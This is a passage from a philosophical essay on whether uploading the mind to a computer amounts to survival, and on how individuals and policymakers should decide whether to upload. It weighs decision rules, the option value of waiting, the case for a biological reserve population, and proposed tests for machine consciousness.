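Levy also thinks that uploading is less likely to be death than Agar supposes. He suggests, for example, that on a modified version of the view that we are organisms, a person might not die merely because their consciousness stopped. Agar found this puzzling, and Danaher agrees with him, since uploading seems more dangerous on a view that ties us to a living organism. Agar argues that confidence in thinking computers should fall because the idea is linked to other contested doctrines, such as physicalism, the view that everything is physical. Danaher accepts the point but warns that stringing together enough uncertain propositions can make almost anything look improbable.

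Agar expected a poll of philosophers of mind to show some hostility to Searle. But in the 2020 survey of philosophers in general, most of those who answered agreed with Searle, with 67 percent saying that the Chinese Room does not understand and 18 percent that it does. Many of them evidently still thought that a computer might be conscious, since 39 percent accepted that some future AI systems would be conscious and 27 percent rejected it. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* holds that the question cannot be settled at present, because researchers do not agree on the minimum conditions for consciousness. A 20 percent credence that emulations would not be conscious is therefore hard to dismiss as excessive caution, and it does not include doubts about whether an emulation would be the same person.

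### What a person would give up

Premise 4 rests on the work of the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey, who hopes to reach what he calls longevity escape velocity, the point at which new treatments reliably add more years to people's lives than they take to develop. Anyone alive then with access to the treatments could expect to live about a thousand years. Agar claims only that escape velocity will probably arrive before uploading, and he does not vouch for de Grey's timetable. Uploading requires both a complete neuroscience and a way to convert every relevant feature of the brain into computation.

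Suppose for simplicity that every healthy year is worth the same. Someone with fifty biological years left who could live a thousand as an emulation should upload if p is above 5 percent. If medicine could also give them a thousand biological years, uploading would add nothing to justify the risk. But if they could live ten thousand years as an emulation, they should again upload if p is above 10 percent. Long biological lives therefore support the wager only if an emulation's extra life and abilities are worth little, which is premise 5.

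Danaher also objects that Agar's forecast about which technology will come first doesn't help the person who eventually has to choose. If the treatments don't exist by then, uploading may be her only way to go on living. It might be better for her to accept a treatment that gives her a little more time, in the hope that a better one will follow, but a few more months in a failing body could be worth less than a good chance of an emulated life.

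Agar accepts that uploading could be rational for someone with a terminal illness, as Gäb does for his imagined patient. By the formula, if a patient with one day left would have ten good years as an emulation, uploading is worthwhile at any credence in survival above about 1 in 3,650. Agar treats terminally ill people as a minor exception because he expects medicine to have made them rare. If it hasn't, nearly everyone who doesn't die suddenly will eventually be one of them.

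People could also plan on becoming an exception. Someone who uploads today can expect p × c. If she lives out her biological life before uploading, she can expect b + p × c, provided that the emulated life would be just as good if it started later. Waiting is then better at any value of p, because she gives up almost nothing. She might die in an accident first, though, or dementia might destroy much of what the scan was supposed to preserve. Still, for people without millennial lifespans, the wager is more useful for deciding when to upload than whether to. In a society that followed it, people would mostly upload in old age, so the biological population could keep replacing itself.

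### What a person would gain

Kurzweil expects the gains to be vast. Brain signals travel at about 100 metres per second and electronic signals at about 300 million, so he predicts that an emulated mind would think thousands to millions of times faster and then keep improving. Agar replies that a much larger benefit need not be worth much more to us. Most people would prefer a one-in-ten chance of $1 million to a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million, although both have an average payout of $100,000, because the first million buys most of what they want. Similarly, biological enhancements could let people live much longer, escape disease, learn languages easily and play better bridge. Agar thinks we have few desires that only a superintelligent mind could satisfy.

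The lottery makes uploading look worse than it is, since he is discussing an 80 percent chance of success, not one in a thousand. A closer comparison would be to offer someone who already has $1 million an 80 percent chance of $100 million and a 20 percent chance of ruin. Plenty of sensible people would refuse. Danaher points out two possible reasons. They may think the extra $99 million would add little to their lives, in which case c is lower than it looks and the formula still applies. Or they may be averse to risk itself, in which case Agar has given up maximizing expected value and needs a different principle of rational choice. It is also unclear whether Agar is predicting how people will choose or telling them how they should.

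Levy's objection to premise 5 is more damaging. As Danaher recounts it in another piece for IEET, the appeal of a prize depends on what you already have. Most of us would prefer a guaranteed £1 million to a 1 percent chance of £150 million, but a multimillionaire might well gamble. People who have already enjoyed centuries of health and enhanced intelligence would be like the multimillionaire. Agar considers their improved lives when he says how much they would lose by dying, but uses our present desires when he says how little they would gain by uploading. In the 2011 article he answers a version of this point by saying that we cannot see things as superintelligent beings would before we become them. That is true of us, but the people making the choice would have lived enhanced lives for centuries and might already want more.

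Agar's better argument is that radical enhancement might change what people care about. Most parents would be as horrified to learn that they would soon stop caring about their children as to learn that they would soon be unable to protect them. In his reply to Levy, he adds that a mind on the scale Kurzweil imagines might no longer be an individual. Levy had compared investing in uploading now to a man in his fifties learning bridge, which he doesn't yet enjoy, because he may be glad of it in retirement. Agar answers that the man can foresee a recognizably human retirement, while someone who uploads is gambling on a life they can't comprehend and may not survive to experience.

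This is a good reason to be wary of becoming a superintelligence, but an emulation could think at human speed and keep its human attachments. Danaher makes this point himself, then asks how such a life would differ from an indefinitely long biological one. It might offer too little to justify a 20 percent risk of death for someone who already had a thousand years to look forward to, but the additional time would probably be enough for someone with thirty years left. Agar's conclusion is therefore sound for the long-lived people he describes, if they want to remain much as they are, but it does not extend to everyone who might face the choice.

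### Why one person can hardly hedge

A person considering destructive uploading can't split their bet as an investor does by buying shares in two companies, because they can't upload a third of themselves and keep the rest in reserve. With gradual uploading, someone could stop halfway, and Agar expects people to replace peripheral parts of the brain, such as those that process vision. But the remaining neurons would still age and die, and if the devices were not conscious, the person might already have lost part of their mind.

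Copying the brain without destroying it looks more promising. A woman who does this at forty risks nothing, since she keeps her biological life whether or not uploading is survival. But she still ages, and if she dies at eighty, the emulation has none of her memories from the last forty years. She could repeat the scan every year to narrow that gap, but after the last scan she would still be in her biological body and would still die.

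Whether the emulation would help her depends on what survival is. If Parfit is right that psychological continuity matters and identity does not, she has some reason to regard her death as less bad. Goldwater, in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that uploading could work only if a mind is an abstract object, like a novel, rather than a particular thing, like one printed copy. A person could then have many instances, as a novel has many copies, and a woman with one instance in a body and another in a computer would have hedged. But Goldwater also holds that this view conflicts with the leading theories of personal identity, which treat the mind as a particular thing. On those theories, her copy may outlive her without prolonging her life. Agar objects to copying for a different reason. He doubts that uploads and biological humans could live together on stable terms.

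A population can guard against the chance that uploading is death by having only some of its members upload, an option a single person doesn't have. If half the people in a country of ten million upload, at least five million will be alive afterwards even if uploading is death. The risk is also shared by everyone who uploads. If all ten million had an operation that kills one patient in five, about eight million would survive, but a 20 percent chance that uploading is death is a chance that it would kill all of them. Each citizen might reasonably upload if they valued an emulated life at twice a biological one and were 80 percent confident of surviving. If they all did so, they would risk leaving nobody alive, a loss that none of them would have counted when deciding for themselves.

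## Why a divided population might be the safer choice

An official who sets policy for a whole country, unlike a citizen deciding alone, has to consider that nobody will be left if everyone uploads and uploading is death. How much weight this possibility deserves depends on how to choose under uncertainty, which decision theorists disagree about. Given the same estimates, one respectable rule implies that everyone should upload and another implies that nobody should.

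Suppose there is a fact about whether uploading is survival, but nobody knows what it is. The official's credence in survival, p, is 0.8. A biological life is worth 1 (b = 1). An emulated life is worth 4 if uploading is survival (c = 4) and nothing if it is death. Everyone must choose at once between uploading destructively and staying biological for good, and a fraction f of them upload. If we count the whole population's biological lives as 1, the total value of everyone's lives is:

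- 1 + 3f if uploading is survival, because each person who uploads gains 3
- 1 − f if uploading is death, because each person who uploads loses 1

These totals cover only people who are already alive. If emulations were conscious strangers, their lives would not be included.

| Rule | Share who upload | Total if uploading is survival | Total if uploading is death | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
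| Highest expected total | 100% | 4 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Highest expected square root of the total | 97.3% | 3.92 | 0.03 | 3.14 |
| Minimax regret | 75% | 3.25 | 0.25 | 2.65 |
| Maximin | 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In a country of ten million, nobody would stay biological under the first rule, about 272,000 people would under the second, 2.5 million would under minimax regret, and all ten million would under maximin.

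### Adding up the lives

The simplest rule is to choose whatever has the highest expected total. The official multiplies each total by its probability and adds the results:

0.8 × (1 + 3f) + 0.2 × (1 − f) = 1 + 2.2f.

Expected value rises steadily with f, the fraction of people who upload, so it is best for everyone to upload. Each additional upload adds the same amount, however many people have already uploaded, and the last biological human counts for no more than any other.

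Under this rule there is never a reason to divide the population. As with a single person, uploading is the better choice if p × c exceeds b, which with these values means p must be above 0.25. An official whose credence matched the share of philosophers who chose survival in the 2020 survey, a little over a quarter, would want all ten million people to upload, while a colleague whose credence was a few points lower would want them all to stay biological. Nobody can estimate p that precisely. Near the threshold, choosing the wrong policy lowers the expected total only slightly, but universal uploading could leave nobody alive in the country.

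A society would go through an emulation transition only once, so it could not make up for everyone's death by doing better next time. This weakens a common argument for maximizing an expected total. The argument relies on good and bad luck cancelling out over many separate choices, as they do for an insurance company.

### Caution about the total

A cautious official might think that the step from nobody alive to a million people matters more than the step from nine million to ten. One way to express this is to maximize the expected square root of the total. Quadrupling the total then makes the outcome only twice as good, and the official has to find the f that maximizes

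0.8 × √(1 + 3f) + 0.2 × √(1 − f).

The best value is 143/147, or about 97.3 percent. Some people stay biological at any credence short of certainty, because the square root rises steeply just above zero. But at p = 0.99, only about 450 of the ten million would stay, which is hardly enough to sustain a population.

The size of the reserve also depends on the choice of curve. If the official used the logarithm, which penalizes low totals more heavily, 73 percent would upload and 2.7 million people would stay. No fact about brains or emulations favours either curve. The result also depends on the official applying the curve to the total. If we apply the square root to one citizen's life instead, uploading has an expected value of 0.8 × √4, or 1.6, and staying has a value of 1, so every citizen who was this cautious about their own life would still upload.

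Spreading bets when other people's lives are at stake faces a well-known objection. In *Giving your all* (1997), the economist Steven Landsburg argues that people who want to help others should give all their charitable money to one cause. Investors have good reason to diversify, because buying some Microsoft shares meets much of their need for technology stocks and lets them move on to other investments. A donation to famine relief leaves most of the need unmet, so if famine relief was the best use of the first hundred dollars, it's still the best use of the second. By the same reasoning, saving a million people by uploading them does not make it less important to save the next one.

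Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, reaches a similar conclusion from decision theory. He holds that we should maximize expected welfare, without risk aversion, when choosing between gambles with other people's welfare. The running example helps show why. If everyone uploads, each citizen has an expected value of 3.2. If officials instead draw lots to keep 2.7 percent of citizens biological, each has an expected value of 3.14 before the draw. The cautious policy makes every citizen's prospects slightly worse, so none has a selfish reason to want it.

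The philosopher Lara Buchak, by contrast, argues in *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving* that avoiding risk and disliking unknown probabilities can each be a good reason to divide donations instead of giving everything to the most promising charity. An official who agreed with her could keep a reserve population out of caution alone. But the official would have to explain to the citizens why making a national total less variable justified worsening every person's prospects. If only the lives that make up the total have value, Landsburg and Snowden have the better argument.

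### Choosing without a probability

An official might have no idea whether p is 0.8 or 0.2. In *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, the economist Charles Manski (2009) favours minimax regret for choices of this kind. This rule selects the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest. A policy's regret is the difference between what it achieves and what the official could have achieved by knowing the truth and choosing the best policy.

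If uploading is survival, everyone should have uploaded, and the regret is 3 × (1 − f). If uploading is death, nobody should have, and the regret is f. As more people upload, the first figure falls and the second rises. They meet at f = 75 percent, where the regret is 0.75 whichever way the truth turns out. Manski gives a general formula for a choice between a familiar treatment and a new one. The share who should receive the new one is

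(U − W) / (U − L),

where W is the known value of the familiar treatment, and U and L are the best and worst values that the new one might have. For uploading this is (4 − 1) / (4 − 0), again 75 percent.

Manski uses an imaginary disease, x-pox, to illustrate the appeal of dividing a population. X-pox infects everyone and kills all who go untreated. Doctors have two treatments and know that one works, but not which. Taking both is fatal, so each patient can take only one and will live or die. A health agency can give each treatment to half the population and be certain that half will live, or give everyone the same treatment and risk losing them all. Manski thinks one can reasonably argue for either policy.

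Dividing the population requires a smaller sacrifice for x-pox than for uploading. If the two treatments are equally likely to work, the expected number of survivors is half the population however the agency divides people between them, so the agency can avoid the worst outcome without giving up any expected lives. In the running example, every person who stays biological reduces the expected total. Minimax regret lowers that total from 3.2 to 2.65, which is a large loss to accept for the sake of balance.

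A more serious difficulty is that the rule ignores probability. Suppose the official had good evidence that uploading was 99 percent likely to be death. Under minimax regret, 75 percent of the population, or 7.5 million people, would still upload and almost certainly die. A defender can reply that the rule is only for officials with no usable probability. But philosophers who have spent years on personal identity seldom find every value of p equally reasonable.

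Minimax regret also lets policies that nobody would choose affect the answer. Suppose the official could adopt a third policy for the entire population, worth 3 if uploading is death and 0 if it is survival. The official would reject this policy because its regret could reach 4. But if uploading is death, regret is now measured against this policy's higher value, and the best share to upload falls from 75 percent to 25 percent. It is hard to see why an option the official has rejected should keep five million more people biological.

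Manski also considers an ethical objection. When an agency gives different treatments to similar people, they have the same chance beforehand but end up with different outcomes. Democracies usually want similar people to be treated alike in the end, though they accept random tax audits, jury service and draft lotteries. The hedge largely avoids this problem because people decide for themselves whether to upload, but their choices may not produce the proportions the official calculated. If 95 percent of citizens wanted to upload, an official aiming for 75 percent would have to turn away two million of them.

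Maximin is more cautious still. Its followers look only at the worst outcome of each policy and choose the policy whose worst outcome is best. If anyone uploads, the worst outcome is that uploading is death, which gives a total of 1 − f. That total is highest when nobody uploads, so someone who follows maximin would ban uploading rather than hedge by dividing the population, even if p were 0.999 and an emulated life were worth a thousand biological ones. Maximin makes sense when the safe option is already good enough and the worst outcome is intolerable, but people dying of cancer may not think the safe option is good enough.

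### When a minimum is enough

The blog post *The one charity theorem* sets out the mathematical basis for Landsburg's advice to donors. If the good that charities do varies smoothly with the money they receive, and a donor has only a little to give, each dollar given to a charity does about as much good as the last, so the donor should give everything to the charity where a dollar does the most good. An official deciding for an entire population isn't making a small contribution, and the value at stake may not vary smoothly with the number of survivors. If humanity's survival is valuable in itself, a few people could secure all of that value.

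Suppose this threshold value, K, is additional to the value of the lives already counted. If everyone uploads, humanity continues only if uploading is survival, so the expected contribution is 0.8K. If 1 percent stay biological and can sustain themselves, humanity continues either way and the contribution is K. Keeping them biological lowers the expected total by 2.2 × 0.01 = 0.022 but adds 0.2K, so it is worthwhile once K exceeds 0.11. In the country of ten million, humanity's continuation would have to be worth more than 1.1 million biological lives.

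Derek Parfit compared three outcomes near the end of *Reasons and Persons*: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war. Anyone who agrees will put K well above 0.11, because Parfit was comparing the loss of the last 1 percent of humanity with the loss of the other 99 percent.

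This is the strongest argument for a small reserve because it requires no special attitude to risk. The official still maximizes expected value, as Landsburg and Snowden recommend, but includes one more thing of value in the sum. The official doesn't have to choose an arbitrary curve, and the probability still counts. Citizens would also lose little. If officials chose the 1 percent by lottery, each citizen's expected value would fall by less than 1 percent. If people chose for themselves, it would fall even less, since those who stayed would mostly be people who doubted that uploading was survival or did not much want an emulated life. A citizen with a credence of 0.25 in survival would give up nothing by staying.

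The argument does not justify a large reserve. Once enough people stay for humanity to continue, each further person who stays gives up the usual 2.2 and adds nothing to K. In this example, a reserve is worthwhile only if K is more than eleven times the smallest sufficient share of the population. If a self-sustaining civilization needed 10 percent of the population, K would have to exceed 1.1, slightly more than the value of everybody's present life. The required K also rises with confidence in uploading. For a reserve of 1 percent, it is about 3 at p = 0.99 and about 30 at p = 0.999.

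The case for a reserve also depends on why uploading might be death. Emulations that were conscious, but were not the people who uploaded, might still carry humanity on, while unconscious ones presumably could not. Suppose that half of the official's 20 percent doubt is about these conscious strangers, and that they would count as humanity. The reserve then gains only 0.1K, and K has to exceed 0.22. If all of the doubt is about conscious strangers, the reserve gains nothing from K, no matter how terrible the deaths would be.

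### Why humanity's continuing might matter

Billions of people will die even if humanity never goes extinct, so their deaths cannot be the only thing that makes extinction bad. Mogensen suggests in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that the key difference is whether others survive them. Philosophers explain why that matters in different ways, and some explanations support a threshold better than others.

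Frick (2020), in *On the survival of humanity*, contrasts two reasons for keeping humanity going. The first is that we have reason to maximize the number of happy lives ever lived. Although this favours more lives, the reserve could still have a threshold size, because populations can grow back. If 100,000 survivors increased by 1 percent a year, they would number ten million in less than five centuries. Over a long future, the number of lives would therefore depend far more on whether anyone survived than on how many did. On this view, K is the value of all the future biological lives that the reserve makes possible if uploading is death, and it could easily be many times the value of the people alive today.

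Many people see no reason to create a life just because it would be happy. Most of us think it wrong to make an existing child miserable, but feel no duty to have another child who would enjoy life. Frick discusses a version of this thought, the intuition of neutrality. His second account avoids the issue by treating humanity as having final value, meaning that it is worth valuing for its own sake. The appropriate response to that value is to try to sustain humanity, much as someone who values a language will want it to go on being spoken without wanting as many speakers as possible.

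Final value fits a threshold well if all that matters is that humanity continues, since it continues with 100,000 members just as it does with ten million. It fits less well if we value humanity for its sciences, music and many ways of life, because 100,000 people could keep up only some of them. Suppose K builds up evenly as the reserve grows to 10 percent of the population. Each additional 1 percent then gains 0.02K in expectation and loses 0.022. If K is below 1.1, no reserve is worth keeping on this ground, and if it is above 1.1, the official should keep the full 10 percent.

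The word "humanity" is unclear. The philosophy paper *‘Humanity’* suggests that most people use the word to mean more than all living humans, something closer to a corporate body that exists independently of its members. It also notes that Frick leaves open what the survival of humanity would consist in. If such a body could pass from biological members to emulated ones, as a university passes from one generation of students to the next, it might continue even after every biological human had died. It is much more doubtful that unconscious emulations could be its members. A university run entirely by machines with no experiences would have buildings and a timetable, but it is hard to believe it would still have what made it worth keeping.

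The political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) gives a different reason to keep what exists. In *Rescuing conservatism*, he defends a bias towards keeping valuable things, even when something more valuable could replace them. One can value a thing as the particular thing it is, not only for how much value it has. A person who loves an old town might refuse to let developers replace it with a better one. Someone with this attitude could want biological humanity to continue even if emulated lives were four times as good.

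Cohen's reason would apply whether or not uploading is survival, since universal uploading would certainly end biological humanity in either case. Keeping 1 percent of the population biological would therefore be worthwhile if the value of what it saved were above 0.022, a fifth of the previous threshold. But this is a case for conservation rather than for a hedge, because it would hold even if everyone knew that uploading was survival. It may also require more than a small reserve, since someone who values biological humanity in this way is unlikely to be content with keeping 1 percent of it.

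The reviewer of Cohen's collection *Finding Oneself in the Other* points out that the bias isn't absolute, so large enough gains could outweigh it. How much it supports a reserve also depends on why we have reason to conserve. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, traces that reason to our psychological attachment to the valuable things in our lives and the pain of losing them. This account supports a reserve least in the case the reserve is meant for, because if everyone has uploaded and emulations are unconscious, nobody is left to feel the loss. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, proposes that someone who judges acts purely by their results can explain many of Cohen's examples by treating properties such as historical significance as valuable in themselves. An official who took that approach could include the value of an old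 and continuous human history in K and still maximize expected value.

None of these accounts gives a figure for K, but 0.11 is a low threshold. An official who would sacrifice a tenth of the population to prevent extinction is already close to it. It would be strange to think extinction is worse than the deaths it involves and still value humanity's continuation at less than 0.11.

### When the doubt is moral

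Some doubts about uploading concern values rather than facts. Two officials might agree that an emulation is conscious, psychologically continuous with the patient, and nevertheless a different individual, but disagree about whether the patient has lost anything worth caring about. Philosophers have separate theories for decisions under moral uncertainty, and some of these offer more support for dividing a population.

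The most popular approach is to maximize expected choiceworthiness. An act's choiceworthiness on a moral view is how strong the reasons for doing it are if that view is correct. We average this across the views, weighting each by our credence in it. If the official has 80 percent credence that an emulated life is as good as surviving and 20 percent that it is no better than death, the average is again 1 + 2.2f, and without K everyone should upload.

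Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, resist this kind of conclusion. They imagine Jane, who wants to give away her fortune and is torn between a moral theory that favours deworming pills for distant children and one that favours local soup kitchens. If she has 60 percent credence that deworming is five times as choiceworthy per dollar as soup kitchens, and 40 percent credence in the reverse, maximizing expected choiceworthiness would mean giving everything to deworming. They find it more attractive for her to divide her money in proportion to her credences. They also doubt that different moral theories always measure value in comparable units. That doubt has less force in the running example, because both views put the same value on a biological life.

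They propose instead that we imagine each moral theory has a representative, who controls a share of the resources equal to the decision maker's credence in the theory and may trade with the others. Jane's representatives have nothing to trade, so she splits her fortune 60 to 40. If we apply this to uploading by treating the population as the resource, 80 percent of the ten million people upload and two million stay biological. A society that makes uploading voluntary cannot assign people to representatives, so this figure is at most a target for policy.

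A related approach, from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (2019), leads to the same figure. It adapts John Nash's theory of bargaining. For each moral view, the official measures how much a policy gains over what would happen without agreement, raises that gain to the power of the credence in that view, and chooses the policy with the largest product. If failure to agree means the worst outcome by each view's standards, the official maximizes (3f)^0.8 × (1 − f)^0.2, and the best f is 80 percent.

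The answer depends on what we assume would happen if the bargaining failed. If everybody would die, 73 percent should upload. If nobody would upload, a representative of the view that uploading is death has nothing to gain from any deal and will refuse them all. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge that bargaining is only a metaphor, and that there is no obvious fact about what would happen if moral theories failed to agree.

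They also point out that, on their bargaining approach, splitting a charitable budget 80 to 20 is exactly as good as holding a lottery with those odds and giving the winning charity everything. Similarly, having 80 percent of people upload is no better than an 80 percent chance that everyone uploads and a 20 percent chance that nobody does. Both have a value of 3.4 if uploading is survival and 0.2 if it is death. But the gamble carries a 16 percent chance that everybody dies, while under the division two million people are sure to live. This is especially awkward for the hedge, because bargaining without K favours a middling number but gives no reason to prefer an actual reserve population to a lottery.

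Adding K changes this because someone who believes that uploading is death now cares about whether humanity continues, as well as how many people stay. A small reserve secures that continuation. If 1 percent is enough and K is above about 0.24, the bargain with the largest product has 99 percent of people uploading. People who believe they would survive uploading then get almost everything they want, and those who believe it is death still get the continuation of humanity.

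*Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, describes a similar compromise over resources. They consider digital minds that could get far more welfare than humans from each unit of resources. For someone who wants the largest total welfare, giving these minds 99.99 percent of all resources and humans 0.01 percent would be about 99.99 percent as good as giving the digital minds everything. For ordinary humans, it might be more than 90 percent as good as keeping everything, because the economy would have grown so much. Shulman and Bostrom give several reasons for such a policy, including hedging against moral error. The compromise works because human needs are modest compared with that wealth, just as a small reserve of biological humans works if humanity's survival is a threshold value.

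The result of bargaining also depends on which decisions a person considers together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who must decide whether to kill one person to save two, and whether to spend a million dollars on helping homeless people or on preventing extinction. She is evenly split between utilitarianism and common-sense morality. If she treats the decisions separately, bargaining leads her to toss a coin for each. If she treats them as one, each theory prevails on the issue where it has more at stake, so she refuses to kill but spends the money on preventing extinction. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this against bargaining. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that Jenny should consider together all the decisions she can make together.

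When people upload is a natural thing to decide along with how many do. The running example forces everyone to choose at once. If people could instead upload at the end of their biological lives, and lost nothing by the delay, the total would be 5 if uploading is survival and 1 if it is death. None of the four rules in the table gives a higher total in either case, so both representatives would have good reason to let the young grow old before they upload.

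## Whether waiting would reveal the answer

People who put off uploading until old age get to live out more of their biological lives, and in the meantime somebody might discover whether uploading is survival. Anyone who stays biological this year can still upload next year, whereas destructive uploading is irreversible. Economists use the term "option value" for the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. A government could keep the choice open for everyone by banning uploading for a time, or for some people by keeping a reserve population of biological humans. But waiting has no option value if no evidence ever arrives, and people die while they wait.

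### What a delay is worth

Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Henry's *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (1974) introduced the idea. A government that clears an old forest for farmland can't get the forest back, but if it leaves the trees standing, it can still clear them later. In an example from the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, nobody yet knows whether a forest contains valuable genetic material. Preserving it for good is worth 320 if it does and 60 if it doesn't, while keeping it for now and clearing it later is worth 140 either way. If both possibilities are equally likely, committing to preserve the forest is worth 190 on average. An official who waits for the answer can preserve a valuable forest and clear an ordinary one, which is worth 230 on average. The official doesn't have to dislike risk to prefer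 waiting. But Fisher (1997) explains in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that waiting has this value only because the decision maker learns something by it.

Now suppose that everybody in the running example delays uploading for one period, and that the truth emerges during that period with probability q. If it doesn't emerge, or if uploading turns out to be survival, people upload as they would have done anyway. The delay helps only if the truth emerges and uploading is death. This has a probability of q × (1 − p), and each person then keeps a biological life worth b. The gain per person is therefore

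q(1 − p)b.

With p = 0.8 and q = 0.1, this comes to 0.02b. Delay is worthwhile only if the average person loses less than 2 percent of the value of a biological life by waiting, which is one year for someone with fifty years left. Option value can be small in practice too. The OECD chapter describes a study of tropical forest in Costa Rica in which option value justified more conservation but mattered much less than estimating the ordinary benefits correctly.

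In the country of ten million, the gain would be worth 200,000 biological lives. But if people there die at the current world rate, about 75,000 would die in each year of a total ban, and each would lose an upload with an expected value of 3.2 biological lives. Those losses would cancel out the gain in about ten months. The OECD chapter describes a similar problem for governments dealing with climate change. Waiting for better science lets them avoid spending money they can't recover, but the planet may keep warming irreversibly in the meantime. A ban on uploading would do much less harm if it exempted the dying, since healthy people lose little by waiting.

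A reserve keeps part of the option value without making anyone else wait. If officials chose 1 percent of the country at random to stay, they would keep about 1 percent of the gain. Volunteers would probably keep more. Someone whose credence in survival is 0.2 would refuse to upload for now, since 0.2 × 4 is less than 1. If uploading then proved to be survival, they could still upload and gain the equivalent of three biological lives. If the chance of learning the truth is 10 percent (q = 0.1), the option to upload later is worth 0.1 × 0.2 × 3, or 6 percent of a biological life. The reserve would also have children, so a discovery two centuries from now would still be useful to someone. Even if q were zero, the reserve could be worth keeping so that humanity continues.

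The formula assumes that waiting reveals the whole truth. Weaker evidence has value only if it changes what people do. If only the expected total counts, an official whose credence falls from 0.8 to 0.4 should still want everyone to upload, because the threshold in the running example is 0.25. People who expect less from an emulated life are closer to their own thresholds, so weaker evidence could change their decision.

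Whether waiting would reveal the answer also depends on where the evidence comes from. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed "independent learning", in which information arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land. Brain research might produce evidence this way. But if we can learn about emulations only by making and studying them, a total ban would reduce q to zero. The hedge would then be more informative than a ban, because some people would upload while others watched. Non-destructive scanning, if it became possible, would provide emulations to study without killing the volunteers.

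### Replacing part of a brain

The most direct experiment would be to replace part of somebody's brain with electronics and ask whether anything had changed. Agar imagines surgeons who remove the tissue responsible for arithmetic, store it safely and put in an implant that calculates in a similar way. They ask the patient to multiply 5 by 5 and say whether it feels different. Agar doubts that the patient would notice a difference even if the implant had no thoughts, because the patient is mostly aware of having the answer and getting ready to say it, and the rest of the brain still does that. If the patient adds up the fives one at a time, the implant can send each subtotal to the conscious part of the brain. Agar compares gradual replacement to having Alzheimer's disease and an electronic assistant that supplies every forgotten name. A patient with perfect implants would never have the failures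 that tend to show people with Alzheimer's what they have lost.

Arithmetic may be a poor choice because it involves so little experience that could be lost. The philosopher Susan Schneider (2016) proposes a "chip test" on a part of the brain that contributes to consciousness. Surgeons replace some of the tissue involved in vision with chips while you are awake, and if part of your visual field disappears, you will probably notice. If patients still lost some of their experience after engineers had spent years improving the chips, the chips would probably be made of the wrong material for consciousness. If patients lost nothing, the material would be suitable in principle, but a machine made from it might still be organized in the wrong way. A successful test of chips in a living brain would therefore not show whether a program on an ordinary server was conscious.

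Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020) argue in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness* that a chip could pass Schneider's test without supporting any experience. Suppose the chip replaces a region that normally produces the feeling of thirst. When the patient introspects, another part of the brain queries the chip, and a good chip returns the signal the tissue would have returned. The patient concludes that they still feel thirsty, whether or not they do. Engineers could produce such a chip without meaning to, by copying the region's function well. Schneider, however, thinks it would take a deliberate and expensive effort at deception, which we would probably know about.

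Udell and Schwitzgebel call this an audience problem. People who already trust the reports of a fully electronic brain don't need the test. Those who don't trust them have little reason to trust the reports of someone whose brain is nine-tenths electronic, or to assume that the reports became unreliable only at the end.

The test could still expose bad engineering. If a patient reported a gap in their vision, the chip had failed to do something that the tissue did. Such failures might be common. *AI and Consciousness* (Schwitzgebel, 2026) cites the philosopher Rosa Cao, who has emphasized how much a neuron's activity depends on fine biological detail, including tens of thousands of ion channels, diffusing gases and blood chemistry. Schwitzgebel thinks that probably only another biological neuron could match all of it. But an emulation that behaved exactly as the person did would not report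 such gaps.

The best argument that consciousness would survive the surgery is a thought experiment from Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. Suppose a robot made of chips has the same functional organization as you but no experiences. Surgeons could turn you into this robot one neuron at a time, so your experiences would have to either vanish suddenly or fade. It would be bizarre if replacing a single neuron could end them. But if they fade, someone will be halfway through the change. Chalmers calls him Joe. At a basketball game, Joe sees the bright red and yellow uniforms as pale pink and murky brown, but insists that they are vivid. He is rational and alert, yet wrong about everything he experiences. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he thinks the robot is probably conscious, though he does not offer the argument as proof. Mogensen, in *How to resist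 the Fading Qualia Argument*, replies that we can resist it if consciousness has vague boundaries and conscious brain activity has a certain holistic structure.

This dispute might reasonably change someone's current credence in survival, but it does little to raise q. Performing the surgery would not settle the dispute, because Chalmers and his opponents already agree about what Joe would say.

### Asking the emulations

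By the time most people had to decide about uploading, there might be many emulations that could be asked if they were conscious. Kurzweil expects machines to convince us that they are, and says they will make people laugh and cry and get angry with anyone who doubts them. Agar answers that Searle would predict the same behaviour. An unconscious emulation would not be knowingly lying. If challenged, it would go through the machine equivalent of introspection and insist that it was conscious, because the original brain would have done the same.

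Schneider and Edwin Turner designed a different test, for machines that have not learned about consciousness from us. As Udell and Schwitzgebel describe it, the testers cut the machine off from the internet and keep it from learning much about minds. They then ask it about ideas such as swapping bodies or surviving the deletion of its program. If it grasps these ideas easily, the best explanation may be that it has experiences of its own to draw on. An emulation of an adult could not take this test, because it would remember what the person had learned about minds over a lifetime. Researchers could emulate a newborn's brain and raise it in isolation, but that would be appalling if it was conscious. They would also have copied whatever brain structures lead humans to talk this way, so the emulation might do the same even if it was not conscious.

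### Relying on a theory

With a reliable theory of consciousness, researchers could examine how an emulation worked to tell whether it was conscious. Schwitzgebel argues that we will not have such a theory before we have made thousands or millions of machines whose consciousness is in dispute. He lists ten features that might be essential to consciousness, such as belonging to a single unified stream and being available for reasoning and memory. He argues that we can't learn which of these are essential through introspection or by analyzing the concept, and he doesn't expect scientists to find out soon. The leading theories also differ on machine consciousness. Three researchers, including the main advocate of one prominent theory, argued in 2017 that a few changes could make a self-driving car conscious. Other experts think conscious machines are far off, if they are possible at all.

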